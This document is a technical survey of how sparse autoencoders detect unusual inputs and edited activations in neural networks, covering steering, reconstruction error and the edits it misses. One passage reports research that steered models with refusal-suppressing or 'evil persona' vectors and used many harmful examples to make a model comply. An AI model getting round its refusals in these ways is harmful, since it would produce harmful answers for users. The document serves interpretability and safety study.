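Some detectors for image models use an SAE's code and ignore its reconstruction error. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained TopK SAEs on several layers of an image classifier and averaged the codes of the training examples in each class. They scored each new image by the cosine similarity between its code and the average code of the class the classifier predicted. This score is high if both codes use the same latents in similar proportions.

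The SAE method had an average AUC of 0.924 over eight collections of unusual images for a vision transformer, an image model with a similar design to a language model. The best of seven other methods, a version of Mahalanobis distance, averaged 0.894. For ResNet-50, an older kind of network, the SAE method was barely ahead of the best alternative, at 0.896 against 0.893.

The best layer for detection also depended on the type of input. Artificially corrupted photographs were easiest to detect in earlier layers, and some images of unfamiliar objects in the last layer. A detector that uses only one layer could therefore miss an abnormality that is easy to detect in another.

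In *Sparsity as a Key*, Shin and Kim (2026) compared the codes of unusual and normal images, using a TopK SAE with 7,680 latents, of which 128 are active at a time. An unusual image tended to activate the usual latents of whichever class the model assigned it to, but more weakly. For example, when the model mistook nature photographs for plant pots, the photographs activated many of the latents for plant pots but hardly any of those for rosehips. The activity was also less concentrated in the class's strongest latents.

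Their score measures this difference in proportions, and its average AUC was 0.873, just below the best alternative's 0.876. When they set each detector's threshold to accept 95% of normal images, theirs wrongly accepted 41% of the unusual ones, the lowest rate of any method they tested.

Oh and colleagues argue that a fixed number of active latents helps detection. Without this limit, an unusual image might activate many latents weakly, which could hide the change in pattern. Suresh and colleagues use those extra latents as their signal. Karmacharya and colleagues also fix the number but consider this a limitation, because some normal images may need more latents than others. None of the three papers tests both approaches on the same activations.

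The image studies don't report how well reconstruction error works on the same images either. They show that a code can reveal unusual inputs even when the number of active latents is fixed. Using only reconstruction error discards this information.

### Steering only when the error is low

In *Beyond Interpretability*, Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025) used reconstruction error to decide whether to edit an activation. They worked with CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same space. CLIP can classify an image by finding the label whose text is closest to it, without training on that set of labels. They aimed to improve its accuracy by steering the image's activation in the last layer.

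Their method encodes the activation with a TopK SAE, multiplies every active latent by a number $\gamma$ greater than 1, and decodes the result. It then adds the change in the reconstruction to the original activation, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$. If $b$ is the constant vector in the SAE's decoder, the reconstruction is $\hat{x} = Dz + b$, and the change is $(\gamma - 1)Dz$. Writing $\alpha$ for $\lambda(\gamma - 1)$, the steered activation is

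$$x + \alpha(\hat{x} - b) = x + \alpha(x - b) - \alpha(x - \hat{x})$$

Finally, the method rescales the result to the original length. The vector $b$ is close to the average activation, so the term $\alpha(x - b)$ exaggerates how this image differs from the average. The last term is the reconstruction error, which the edit adds by accident.

For a single activation, FVU is the squared reconstruction error divided by the squared distance from the average activation, so the accidental term is about $\sqrt{\mathrm{FVU}}$ times as long as the intended one. It is 46% as long at an FVU of 0.21 and 139% as long at 1.93. Chatzoudis and colleagues concluded that FVU should show when steering is unreliable.

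Steering can be harmless even when the FVU is high. If the SAE returned $b$ for every image, the FVU would be about 1, but the two terms would cancel and the edit would do nothing.

Steering with a separate SAE for each dataset improved accuracy on all nine datasets, by 0.5 to 3.5 percentage points. The researchers then trained one shared SAE on three of the datasets (CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs) and used it on all nine. They added a gate that left an image unsteered if its FVU was above a threshold. They set the threshold using only the training images from CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, and in the version shown here 99% of those images fell below it. The table gives CLIP's accuracy in percent.

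| Dataset | No steering | Every image steered | With the gate | Share of images steered with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.07 | 64.63 | 64.63 | 100% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 56.64 | 59.73 | 58.65 | 98.6% |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 51.76 | 48.81 | 51.79 | 0.6% |
| Aircraft | 24.87 | 18.57 | 24.87 | 0.1% |
| SUN (scenes) | 51.79 | 45.78 | 51.92 | 7.0% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 31.61 | 30.76 | 31.57 | 85.5% |
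| Food101 | 80.72 | 81.06 | 80.70 | 0.9% |
| Flower102 | 63.70 | 64.11 | 64.34 | 22.7% |
| Caltech101 (objects) | 78.53 | 79.72 | 78.76 | 23.8% |

Without the gate, steering lowered accuracy on aircraft and scenes by about 6 points each, on birds by 3 and on satellite images by almost 1. The gate restored accuracy on all four to roughly its level without steering. On aircraft and birds, it did this by turning steering off for nearly every image.

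The gate also blocked steering that would have helped. On the food dataset, it rejected 99% of images, although steering all of them would have raised accuracy slightly. On Caltech101, it cut a 1.2-point gain by about 1 point. In these two datasets, a high FVU was a poor predictor of whether steering would do harm.

A stricter gate, with a threshold that only 90% of the training images met, did worse on satellite images. It steered 54% of them, and accuracy fell to 30.39%, lower than with no steering or with steering for every image. This would mean that steering reduced accuracy on the images with low FVU and helped slightly on the others, whereas the gate is based on the opposite assumption.

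But the results for this stricter gate may not be fully comparable with the rest. On CIFAR-100, it skipped only 0.07% of images, yet accuracy was 0.36 points lower than with no gate. Skipping so few images can't change accuracy by more than 0.07 points, so something else must have differed between the runs. The Tiny-ImageNet results show a similar discrepancy with the loosest gate.

A high error doesn't always mean that the data is unfamiliar. The bird photographs were part of the shared SAE's training data, but their FVU was about 1.93, so the SAE reconstructed them less accurately than a constant average would have. CUB-200 is much smaller than the other two training datasets, so errors on birds probably had little effect on the total training loss. If the calculation used the average bird photograph, the similarity among the photographs would also have raised the FVU by making its denominator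 small.

A more accurate SAE also does not always steer better, because reconstructing an activation is a different task from finding the directions that help to classify it. In another experiment, Chatzoudis and colleagues used class labels to train SAEs that gave images of the same class similar codes. Increasing the weight of this goal raised the FVU on CIFAR-100 from 0.34 to 0.57, but it also raised accuracy with steering from 68.8% to 70.8%.

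The gate measures the FVU of the activation before the edit, so it tests whether the SAE represents the image well enough to construct a useful edit. It can't detect an edit that moves a well-reconstructed activation too far.

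## Which edits can a sparse autoencoder not detect?

An SAE's reconstruction error stays exactly the same after an edit of any size if the edit moves the activation along the SAE's decoder directions and the encoder changes the code to match. Researchers often steer models with edits along these directions.

### Edits along decoder directions

Let $x$ be an activation with code $z$ and error vector $e = x - (Dz + b)$. Suppose we want the latents to have the values $z'$ instead. We can add the difference between the two decoded vectors to the activation:

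$$\tilde{x} = x + D(z' - z)$$

*Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) uses edits like this to give one sentence some of the latent values of another. They leave the original reconstruction error in place. If the encoder then maps $\tilde{x}$ to the code $z'$, the new error vector is

$$\tilde{x} - (Dz' + b) = x + Dz' - Dz - Dz' - b = x - (Dz + b) = e$$

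The edit leaves the whole error vector unchanged, not just its length, however large $z' - z$ is. If the original error has length 10 and the edit adds 500 times a decoder direction of length 1, the activation moves by 500 and the error still has length 10.

Switching a latent off is another edit that a sparse autoencoder may not detect. Setting latent $i$ to zero is the same as subtracting $z_i d_i$ from the activation (*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, 2026). If the encoder then returns zero for that latent and the same values as before for the others, the reconstruction error doesn't change.

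Luo and colleagues' denoising results suggest that strong steering along SAE decoder directions pushes activations off-manifold, yet these are the edits that reconstruction error is least likely to detect.

### When the encoder gets the edit wrong

The derivation assumes that the encoder returns the intended code. Adding $m d_i$ to the activation changes latent $j$'s score by $m\,(w_j \cdot d_i)$, where $w_j$ is the encoder's weight vector for that latent. The encoder responds correctly if $w_i \cdot d_i = 1$ and $w_j \cdot d_i = 0$ for every other latent. Small departures from these values have small effects. For example, if $w_i \cdot d_i$ is 0.98, an edit of length 50 changes the error vector by only 1.

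The latent may also be off before the edit. Suppose its score is −2 and the edit adds 30 times its decoder direction. An ordinary ReLU encoder returns a strength of 28, so the error vector changes by 2, as it would for an edit of 300. In a JumpReLU SAE with a threshold of 5, the latent stays off until the edit reaches 7, and until then the whole edit becomes error. Once the latent switches on, the change in the error falls from 7 to 2, so a small edit can be easier to detect than a large one.

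Interference between latents can make an edit detectable. Suppose two decoder directions are $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, and the encoder uses the same vectors as its weights. Adding $m d_1$ raises the first latent by $m$ and the second by $0.6m$, assuming both are already active. The reconstruction moves by $(1.36m, 0.48m)$ instead of $(m, 0)$, so the error changes by a vector of length $0.6m$. A better encoder, with weights $w_1 = (1, -0.75)$ and $w_2 = (0, 1.25)$, would miss this edit because the second latent wouldn't respond and the error wouldn't change.

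Very large edits are likely to cause some interference. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random unit vectors typically have a dot product of about 0.016, but the largest of 65,536 such dot products would be about 0.067. If the latent with that largest dot product has a score 3 below the level at which it switches on, an edit with a length of about 45 will activate it by mistake. Larger edits will activate more latents, and the reconstruction error will usually grow. Trained directions are not random, so the edit size at which this happens will vary between SAEs.

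A decoder direction may match a feature even though the encoder never activates its latent when the feature is present (*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, 2026). Adding that direction to an activation would then increase the reconstruction error by roughly the full length of the edit, as if the SAE had never learned the direction.

A cap on the number of active latents gives only limited help in detecting edits. If a TopK SAE is using all $K$ latents, a newly activated latent displaces the weakest one. Suppose the original error has length 10 and the displaced latent had strength 2, in a direction perpendicular to the error. The error rises to about 10.2, however strong the new latent is. If an edit activates 30 new latents and displaces 30 latents of strength 2, all perpendicular to the error and to one another, the error rises to about 14.8. An edit that only strengthens a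 latent already in use displaces no other latent, so the cap does not raise the error.

### Edits against a decoder direction

Latents can't be negative, so subtracting a decoder direction behaves differently from adding it. If a latent has strength 5, subtracting up to 5 times its decoder direction can leave the error unchanged. Subtracting 20 times the direction would require a strength of −15, which the SAE can't represent.

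Such edits are common, because a steering vector that increases some concepts usually reduces others. In *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) studied a vector that makes Gemma 2 2B more willing to accept correction. They calculated it from the difference between the model's activations on two groups of prompts. Of the latents active on either group, 51.2% were more active on the prompts that the vector steers away from.

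Another latent can partly hide a push in the negative direction. Mayne and colleagues found two latents whose decoder directions had a cosine similarity of −0.82, so moving against one moves largely along the other. If an edit pushes a distance $m$ against the first direction when its latent is off, the second latent can rebuild at most $0.82m$ of the movement, which leaves an error of about $0.57m$. A large enough edit should therefore still be visible.

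To find out whether an SAE detects an edit, one has to encode the activation before and after it. Encoding the steering vector by itself to see whether the SAE reconstructs it can be misleading. Mayne and colleagues found that their vector was so much shorter than a normal activation that the encoder's constant terms dominated the result. The strongest latent had a value of 95.0 for the steering vector and 89.1 for a vector of zeros. Lengthening the vector didn't solve the problem, because it still lacked components that every normal activation contains.

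### Forbidden combinations

An edit can also be undetectable without making any latent unusually strong. Suppose the ordinary activations are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and an SAE with one latent for each coordinate reconstructs both perfectly. The point $(1, 1)$ is a distance of 1 from the nearest ordinary activation, but the SAE also reconstructs it perfectly by activating both latents, because it has not learned that the two features never occur together.

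Counting the active latents would detect this edit, because L0 rises from 1 to 2, but it would miss some other forbidden combinations. For example, the ordinary activations might be $(1, 0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 0, 1)$, which each use two latents. The point $(1, 0, 0, 1)$ also uses two, each at its normal strength, and has no reconstruction error, even though its distance from either ordinary activation is $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41.

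The straight-line edits between weekdays may be a real example. If an SAE had one latent for each day, it could reconstruct the midpoint between Monday and Thursday by activating each of those two latents at half strength. Wurgaft and colleagues showed that such paths produce unnatural answers, but they didn't test whether an SAE would reconstruct the points along the paths.

### Activations assembled from latents

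*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* tests whether a language model treats unfamiliar combinations of latents like real activations. The researchers encoded a real activation from the start of GPT-2 small's second layer, replaced its active latents with others, and decoded the result. They kept the strengths of the original latents and chose the replacements in three ways:

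- They picked latents at random.
- They replaced each latent with one of the ten whose frequency of activation was most similar.
- They chose a new strongest latent with a frequency similar to the original's, then picked the others so that their angles to it matched the angles in the real activation.

They then moved real activations towards these synthetic ones and recorded the step at which the final layer's response rose most steeply. For comparison, they also moved activations towards other real activations and towards random points with the same mean and covariance. They ran one version with steps of a fixed length and another in which each step covered 1% of the distance to the target.

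The table gives the average step at which the response rose most steeply. The difference from real activations is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

| Target | Average step, equal lengths | Difference from real | Average step, equal percentages | Difference from real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 41 | 0 | 52 | 0 |
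| Latents with matched angles | 43 | 0.11 | 56 | 0.22 |
| Latents with similar frequencies | 50 | 0.31 | 57 | 0.27 |
| Random latents | 51 | 0.39 | 55 | 0.19 |
| Random point | 52 | 0.44 | 65 | 0.62 |

Matching the angles made the synthetic activations behave much more like real ones when the steps had equal length. Part of this advantage arose because the activations that matched only frequency were further from the starting points. The advantage mostly disappeared with steps of equal percentage. The paper's text describes random latents as the worst of the three methods in this version, but they are slightly closer to real activations than the other two in its figures.

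A second test started from the synthetic activations and moved them towards random points. The researchers recorded how soon the final layer had changed by a fixed amount. Real activations took the longest to reach that change, as expected if they sit on plateaus. Activations with matched angles reached it about as soon as random points did, and those with similar frequencies reached it soonest. Choosing a realistic number of realistic latents was therefore not enough to produce a normal state.

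The SAE's imperfect reconstructions explain little of the difference. When used as targets, reconstructions of real activations differed from the real activations by only 0.02 with steps of equal length and 0.11 with steps of equal percentage. They also had plateaus around them. Most of the abnormal behaviour therefore came from combining the wrong latents.

Even so, the experiment doesn't show that reconstruction error would miss these states, because the researchers didn't pass the synthetic activations back through the SAE. They made each activation from a code that reproduces it exactly, but the encoder might return a different code. If it returned the original code, reconstruction error would miss the state, and so would other scores based on the SAE. The number of active latents and their strengths match those of a real activation, so L0 would be normal. When the latents' frequencies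 also match, Suresh and colleagues' energy score would be nearly normal. The evidence comes from a single layer of GPT-2 small.

### Removing one of several latents

Even deleting a latent can produce an abnormal state. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* shows that an SAE can rebuild the direction that dominates a model's variance from several latents that also have components perpendicular to it, as long as those components cancel. Deleting one of these latents leaves a perpendicular component that no longer cancels.

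Suppose the activation is $v$, a vector of length 1, and $u$ is a perpendicular direction of the same length. The SAE has two decoder directions, each at an angle $\theta$ to $v$:

$$d_+ = \cos\theta\, v + \sin\theta\, u, \qquad d_- = \cos\theta\, v - \sin\theta\, u$$

If both latents have strength $1/(2\cos\theta)$, their contributions sum to $v$. At 60 degrees the strength is 1, so $v = d_+ + d_-$. Removing the first latent leaves $d_-$, which is $0.5v - 0.87u$. The edit has therefore added a large component along $u$, where the original activation had none. At 80 degrees the added component would be 2.84, almost three times the length of the original activation. Removing both latents leaves no component along $u$.

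Whether reconstruction error detects this depends on the encoder. One encoder that fits the original activations perfectly measures only how much of $v$ is present and divides it equally between the two latents. At 60 degrees, it reconstructs the edited activation as $0.5v$, so the error is 0.87 and reveals the whole sideways component. Another encoder also uses the $u$ component to tell the latents apart. Its weights are

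$$w_\pm = \frac{v}{2\cos\theta} \pm \frac{u}{2\sin\theta}$$

This encoder reconstructs the original activations as well as the other does, but it also reconstructs $d_-$ with zero error. If ordinary activations never vary along $u$, training does not favor either encoder.

The sideways components can strongly affect the model's loss. The paper tested the 50 latents in GPT-2 whose removal raised the loss most. Removing them one at a time from the reconstruction gave increases that added up to 4.83. Removing only the sideways part of each latent gave a total of 4.71, and removing only the part along the dominant direction gave 0.06. In eight other models, the total for the sideways parts was between 71% and 107% of the total for whole latents. The paper didn't measure the reconstruction error of the edited states, so it doesn't show which of these deletions an SAE would detect.

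A penalty on the latents' strengths, which TopK lacks, discourages this arrangement during training. At 60 degrees, the two latents need a total strength of 2 to rebuild a vector that one aligned latent could rebuild with a strength of 1.

### States that no prompt can produce

An edited state may be abnormal just because no prompt could have produced it. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, with probability 1, no prompt can produce a steered activation. "Non-surjective" means that the function from prompts to activations can't produce every point in activation space.

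Their proof compares a steered activation from one prompt with an ordinary activation from another. The squared distance between them is a real-analytic function of the model's parameters, which means it equals its Taylor series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of parameters with no volume. The researchers rule out the first possibility by constructing one choice of parameters for which the distance isn't zero. Prompts are countable, meaning they can be put in a numbered list, and a countable collection of sets with no volume still has no volume. So for almost every choice of parameters, no prompt produces the steered activation without steering.

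One theorem covers steering vectors drawn at random. Another covers the usual method of subtracting one group's average activation from another's, if each group has at least two prompts and the prompts differ enough in length and wording. A third covers a vector designed to match another prompt's activation exactly at one token, where the match almost surely fails at the next token.

The theorems require smooth nonlinearities such as GELU, randomly chosen initial parameters, a finite number of training steps and exact arithmetic. Real models round their numbers, so they have only finitely many possible states, and the theorems can't rule out exact matches. Mishra and colleagues obtained similar experimental results with a model whose weights they rounded to four bits, but the theorems don't cover that model.

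### Unreachable does not mean far away

An unreachable state can be extremely close to a reachable one. Suppose prompts could produce every fraction between 0 and 1 and no other numbers. Almost every number in that interval would be unreachable, because the fractions are countable, but each would have fractions arbitrarily close to it. For example, 0.5 plus $\sqrt{2}$ billionths would be unreachable, but it is less than two billionths away from 0.5, which is reachable.

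The theorems about steering also apply to edits of any nonzero size, so even an edit too small to affect the output would almost surely produce a state that no prompt can reach. Reconstruction error can't detect such an edit, and there would be little reason to want it to. Mishra and colleagues call steered activations off-manifold because prompts can't reach them, but these activations could still be close to ordinary ones. Their paper leaves the question of distance for future work.

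Conversely, a reachable state can be far from ordinary ones. Any string of tokens, including pages of random characters, is a prompt, so the activations it produces are reachable by definition.

Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, prove that GPT-style transformers can produce any output if the input can be any sequence of vectors, not just those for real tokens. Each layer rescales its input, processes it, and adds the result to the original input. The rescaling limits the size of what the layer adds. For single numbers, if $f$ is continuous and stays between −1 and 1, then $x + f(x)$ takes every possible value as $x$ varies, because it is continuous and has no upper or lower limit. Steered states are therefore unreachable because prompts consist of discrete tokens, however close those states are to ordinary activations.

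Mishra and colleagues also steered three small models with vectors that suppress refusals or give the model an evil persona, then searched for prompts that would produce the same activations. At each position, their method tries every token in the vocabulary until it finds a match. It recovered the original prompts from unedited activations, but failed at the first token for every steered prompt.

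When the researchers accepted the nearest token instead, they usually got the original prompt back, even with strong steering. Running the recovered prompt produced ordinary behaviour. So the steered activations were unlike those for any token, but were usually still closest to the original activations. At the first token, the distance to the original activation is the length of the added vector, so a shorter vector would have given a closer match. The search also covered only prompts of the same length as the original.

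In a separate test of longer prompts, they put up to 64 examples of harmful answers before a harmful request. With enough examples, the model often complied, as it did under steering, but its activations moved further from the steered ones as the number of examples grew. A prompt and an edit can therefore affect behaviour in similar ways while producing quite different hidden states.

### Edits that raise the error

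Reconstruction error can detect an edit if the SAE fails to rebuild a large part of it. Write $\delta$ for the edit. While the set of active latents $S$ stays the same, the reconstruction changes by $A_S \delta$, so the new error vector is

$$e + (I - A_S)\,\delta$$

Only the second term comes from the edit. It is zero if the SAE reproduces the edit exactly, and $\delta$ if the edit doesn't change the SAE's output.

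A random edit is usually easy to detect if it is large enough. Suppose 50 latents are active in a 4,096-dimensional space and the original error has length 10. On average, about 1.2% of a random edit's squared length lies in the space spanned by the 50 decoder directions. If no other latents switch on, an edit of length 20 will raise the error to about 22. An edit towards a concept that the SAE hasn't learned would also raise the error, even if the resulting activation is ordinary.

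Most steering vectors probably combine a part that the SAE reconstructs with a part that it ignores. Suppose an edit moves an activation 20 units along an active decoder direction and 5 units in a perpendicular direction that the SAE ignores. If the original error has length 10 and is perpendicular to both directions, the new error has length about 11.2. It would still be about 11.2 if the edit moved the activation 200 units along the decoder direction.

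## How should an edit be scored?

An SAE's reconstruction error doesn't change when an edit follows the SAE's own decoder directions, but it can rise when the direction comes from another source. Concept-probe edits are a good test case because their direction comes from a probe.

### Editing with a concept probe

Laguna and colleagues designed these edits for classifiers whose users may want to correct a concept, such as a doctor who tells an X-ray classifier that a fracture is present. They train a probe $q$ on a small set of examples with concept labels. To edit an activation $z$, they search for the activation $z'$ that minimises

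$$\lambda\, \mathcal{L}\big(q(z'), c'\big) + \|z - z'\|_2$$

Here $c'$ holds the desired concept values and $\mathcal{L}$ is the probe's loss on them. The rest of the network then runs from $z'$. A larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on lowering this loss and less on staying near the original activation.

Suppose a linear probe has weights $w$ for a single concept and gives it probability $p$. With the usual log loss, a small step along $w$ lowers the first term by $\lambda \|w\| (1 - p)$ per unit of distance and raises the second by 1. The search therefore stops when

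$$1 - p = \frac{1}{\lambda \|w\|}$$

If $\|w\|$ is 10 and $p$ starts at about 5%, then $\lambda = 0.2$ gives an edit of length 0.30 that raises $p$ to 50%. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the length is 0.41 and $p$ reaches 75%. With $\lambda = 0.8$, the length is 0.49 and $p$ reaches 87.5%. If $\lambda$ is below about 0.105, the activation doesn't move.

In an appendix, Laguna and colleagues tested how $\lambda$ affects the distribution of edited activations in a small network trained on synthetic data. They plotted a batch of activations before and after editing, along the two main directions of variation. The edited activations mostly stayed close to the originals at $\lambda = 0.2$, but many lay outside the originals' region at $\lambda = 0.4$.

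Laguna and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.8$ in their main experiments as an average case, without tuning it. Larger values of $\lambda$ also made the edits better at correcting the network's predictions, so choosing $\lambda$ by that measure alone would favour the edits most likely to leave the ordinary region. They recommend tuning $\lambda$ if the edited activations need to be plausible, but they don't give a numerical measure of plausibility.

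Their plot can't provide one either. The edited layer has 256 units and the plot shows only two directions, so an activation could look normal in the plot but be abnormal in the other 254. An autoencoder would probably reconstruct a shift along the main directions well, so reconstruction error might miss the shift that the plot revealed.

The distance penalty treats every direction alike, but a probe may put most of its weight on directions in which activations hardly vary. Suppose two groups of activations differ by 2 in a coordinate with a standard deviation of 10, and by 1 in a coordinate with a standard deviation of 1. If both groups are normally distributed with the same covariance and the coordinates are independent, the best linear probe weights each coordinate by the difference divided by the variance, which gives 0.02 and 1. The edit is then almost entirely along the second coordinate,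 although the groups differ more in the first. Learning low-variance directions does little to reduce an SAE's training loss, so reconstruction error has a fair chance of detecting edits like this. This is an inference, since Laguna and colleagues didn't use an SAE.

### Choosing the detector and measuring the floor

The SAE that scores an edit should come from the same layer as the edit but should not be the one that produced it. This follows from the algebra of decoder directions rather than from an experiment. A probe edit doesn't use an SAE, so any SAE for that layer will do, unless the editor used that SAE's error to choose $\lambda$ or guide the search. In that case the search may have found a direction that the SAE misses, and a different SAE is needed for the final score. A second SAE trained on the same activations may share some of the first one's weaknesses, so the two scores won't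 be fully independent.

The same problem arises with other autoencoders. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* defines the activation manifold as everything its autoencoder's decoder can output, so an edit that follows this surface is on-manifold by definition, whatever it does to the model. The paper avoids this circularity by scoring the model's outputs instead. It fits a curve to ordinary output probabilities, then adds up how far the edited model's output probabilities lie from that curve along the path of the edit.

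The next step is to measure the error on unedited activations from the same kind of text that the edits will use. Experiments support this step well, showing that the error floor varies between tokens and subjects and that an SAE can fail on a whole dataset. The shared SAE trained by Chatzoudis and colleagues, for example, failed on photographs of birds. If the FVU on unedited activations is close to 1, the SAE is unsuitable for scoring edits to them.

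### Comparing each state with itself

The floor is usually much larger than the effect of an edit. Suppose an activation is 100 from the mean and has an FVU of 0.1. Its error is then $\sqrt{0.1} \times 100$, or 31.6. An edit moves the activation by 10, perpendicular to the existing error, and the SAE doesn't reproduce any of the movement. The new error is

$$\sqrt{31.6^2 + 10^2} = 33.2$$

This is a rise of about 5%. If the errors of ordinary tokens have a standard deviation of 20% of their mean, or 6.3, then the edited activation's error is a quarter of a standard deviation above average. If the errors are also normally distributed, a detector given only the edited activations would have an AUC of about 0.57. Reliably detecting the difference in average error would take roughly 260 edited and 260 unedited tokens.

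Whoever makes the edit has both versions of the activation, so they can subtract the reconstruction error before the edit from the error after it. This cancels the variation between tokens, so the rise of 1.5 is visible from a single pair. I infer that pairing is useful from this arithmetic and the measured variation between tokens.

Even a paired comparison can mislead, because the edit may point against the existing error. If the SAE ignores a displacement $\delta$, the new squared error is

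$$\|e + \delta\|^2 = \|e\|^2 + 2\, e \cdot \delta + \|\delta\|^2$$

and the middle term can be negative. The table shows what happens to the error of 31.6 after a displacement of length 10 in different directions.

| Angle between the displacement and the existing error | Error after the edit | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 degrees | 41.6 | +10.0 |
| 90 degrees | 33.2 | +1.5 |
| 120 degrees | 28.0 | −3.6 |
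| 180 degrees | 21.6 | −10.0 |

The error falls whenever the angle is more than about 99 degrees. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions would almost never be that far from perpendicular, but a deliberate edit could be. For example, if the activation contains a concept with a strength of 10 that the SAE hasn't learned, that concept is part of the error, and removing it lowers the error from 31.6 to 30.

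The solution is to measure how much the error vector changes, as well as its length. Dividing this change by the length of the edit gives the fraction of the edit that the SAE fails to reproduce:

$$u = \frac{\|e(\tilde{x}) - e(x)\|_2}{\|\tilde{x} - x\|_2}$$

In every row of the table, $u$ is 1. It is 0 if the SAE reproduces the edit exactly, and it can exceed 1 if the SAE moves its reconstruction in the wrong direction. $u$ is unreliable for very small edits, because the reconstruction of a TopK or JumpReLU SAE can jump when a latent switches on or off. A high $u$ can mean either that the state is abnormal or that it is normal but involves a concept the SAE hasn't learned.

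### Choosing a comparison

A rise of 1.5 or a $u$ of 1 needs a baseline for comparison. Three other changes of the same length to the same activation can serve as baselines: an isotropic random perturbation, a covariance-matched perturbation, and a step along the difference between two real activations.

For example, suppose the SAE reproduces 90% of the squared length of a covariance-matched change. A change of length 10 adds a vector of length 3.2 to the error, so $u$ is 0.32 and the total error rises only to about 31.8. Isotropic noise of length 10 lies mostly in directions that the SAE doesn't reproduce, so $u$ is close to 1 and the error rises to about 33.2. An edit with an error of 33.2 therefore looks more like isotropic noise than ordinary variation between activations.

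Researchers have used these baselines to judge how much a change disturbs GPT-2 small's predictions. Extending them to changes in reconstruction error is an inference. The step between real activations is probably the most informative of the three if the pair differs mainly in the edited concept, for example two restaurant reviews identical except for tone. It shows how well the SAE reproduces a natural change in that concept. If $u$ is high for both the natural change and the edit, the SAE hasn't learned the concept.

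For a probe edit, one could repeat these measurements at several values of $\lambda$. The length of the edit changes with $\lambda$, so each value needs its own baselines. A reasonable choice would be the largest $\lambda$ for which $u$ stays within the range of natural changes, provided the code and outputs also look normal.

### Checking the code and the outputs

A low $u$ can mean that the edit was ordinary, or that it moved the hidden state too far along the SAE's decoder directions. The SAE's latent activations can distinguish the two. If a latent never exceeds 20 on ordinary text and an edit raises it to 500, the edit is abnormal even if the reconstruction error hasn't changed. Checking L0 and whether the active latents usually occur together is also useful.

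Experiments on unusual inputs show that the code contains information that reconstruction error lacks, and Suresh and colleagues' energy score is one way to use both. But adding a measure of the code to reconstruction error can make detection worse, as Denouden and colleagues found when fives were the normal digit. It seems safer to report the two separately, particularly because nobody knows how to weight them for edits.

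The last check is on outputs that the edit should leave alone. Here the evidence comes from edits themselves. Xu and colleagues wrote a pair of answers to each question, one that expresses the target concept and one that expresses its opposite. If the model gives them probabilities $P_+$ and $P_-$, their two measures are

$$\text{preference} = \log \frac{P_+}{P_-}, \qquad \text{utility} = \log \frac{P_+ + P_-}{1 - P_+ - P_-}$$

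Suppose the two probabilities are both 0.3 before an edit, and 0.27 and 0.03 afterwards. Preference has risen from 0 to 2.2, as intended. Utility has fallen from 0.41 to −0.85, because the total probability of the two sensible answers has dropped from 60% to 30%. A weakness of this measure is that utility also falls when probability moves to a third sensible answer. Tests on unrelated questions would help to distinguish this from a shift to answers that are not sensible.

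The probe used to make an edit is a poor check for side effects on other concepts. In Laguna and colleagues' experiments, $c'$ contained the true values for the concepts being corrected and the probe's original predictions for all the others. The search therefore held the probe's predictions for the other concepts steady, so the probe would show few side effects even if there were some. A separately trained probe, or the network's final output, gives a more independent check.

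### Other measures of distance

Mahalanobis distance and the distance to the nearest real activation are simple alternatives to reconstruction error for scoring an edited state. One can also pass the state through a denoiser and measure how far the denoiser moves it.

A small example shows how much these scores can disagree. Suppose the data form two equal clusters centred at $(-10, 0)$ and $(10, 0)$. Each has a standard deviation of 1 horizontally and 0.1 vertically, and no data point is more than three standard deviations from its cluster's centre in either coordinate. The autoencoder is PCA that keeps one dimension, and the denoiser is the ideal one for normally distributed clusters, with noise of standard deviation 1. The last column gives roughly how many multiplications it takes to score one real activation of 4,096 numbers.

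| Score | Between the clusters, $(0, 0)$ | Beside a cluster, $(10, 1)$ | Beyond a cluster, $(30, 0)$ | Multiplications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 billion (SAE with 65,536 latents) |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0 | 10.0 | 3.0 | 17 million |
| Nearest neighbour | about 7 | about 0.7 | about 17 | 4 billion (one million stored activations) |
| Movement by a denoiser | 0 | 0.99 | 10 | 3.4 billion per step (3.4 billion parameters) |

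Of the four, Mahalanobis distance takes the least compute and reacts most strongly to the point beside the cluster, which is 10 standard deviations away vertically. But it gives the empty midpoint a perfect score. *Genesis Steering* (2026), which uses Mahalanobis distance to model where activations are common, explicitly assumes that all points at the same distance have the same density, which isn't true of the two clusters.

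Only the nearest-neighbour distance detects the midpoint, but it gives the lowest score to the point beside the cluster because it ignores how little the data vary in that direction. It also requires storing many activations, and a million would take up about 8 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Denouden and colleagues considered it too demanding for many practical uses, but it might be acceptable for a few thousand edits in a research project.

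A state can also be close to a real activation that is unrelated to the current input. In one of Wurgaft and colleagues' experiments, the manifold is a curve that folds back on itself, so activations from distant parts of the curve can be arbitrarily close together. Straight-line distance between activations correlated at only 0.06 with distance along the corresponding curve of the model's behaviour. An edit that jumped from one fold to another would have a low nearest-neighbour distance throughout.

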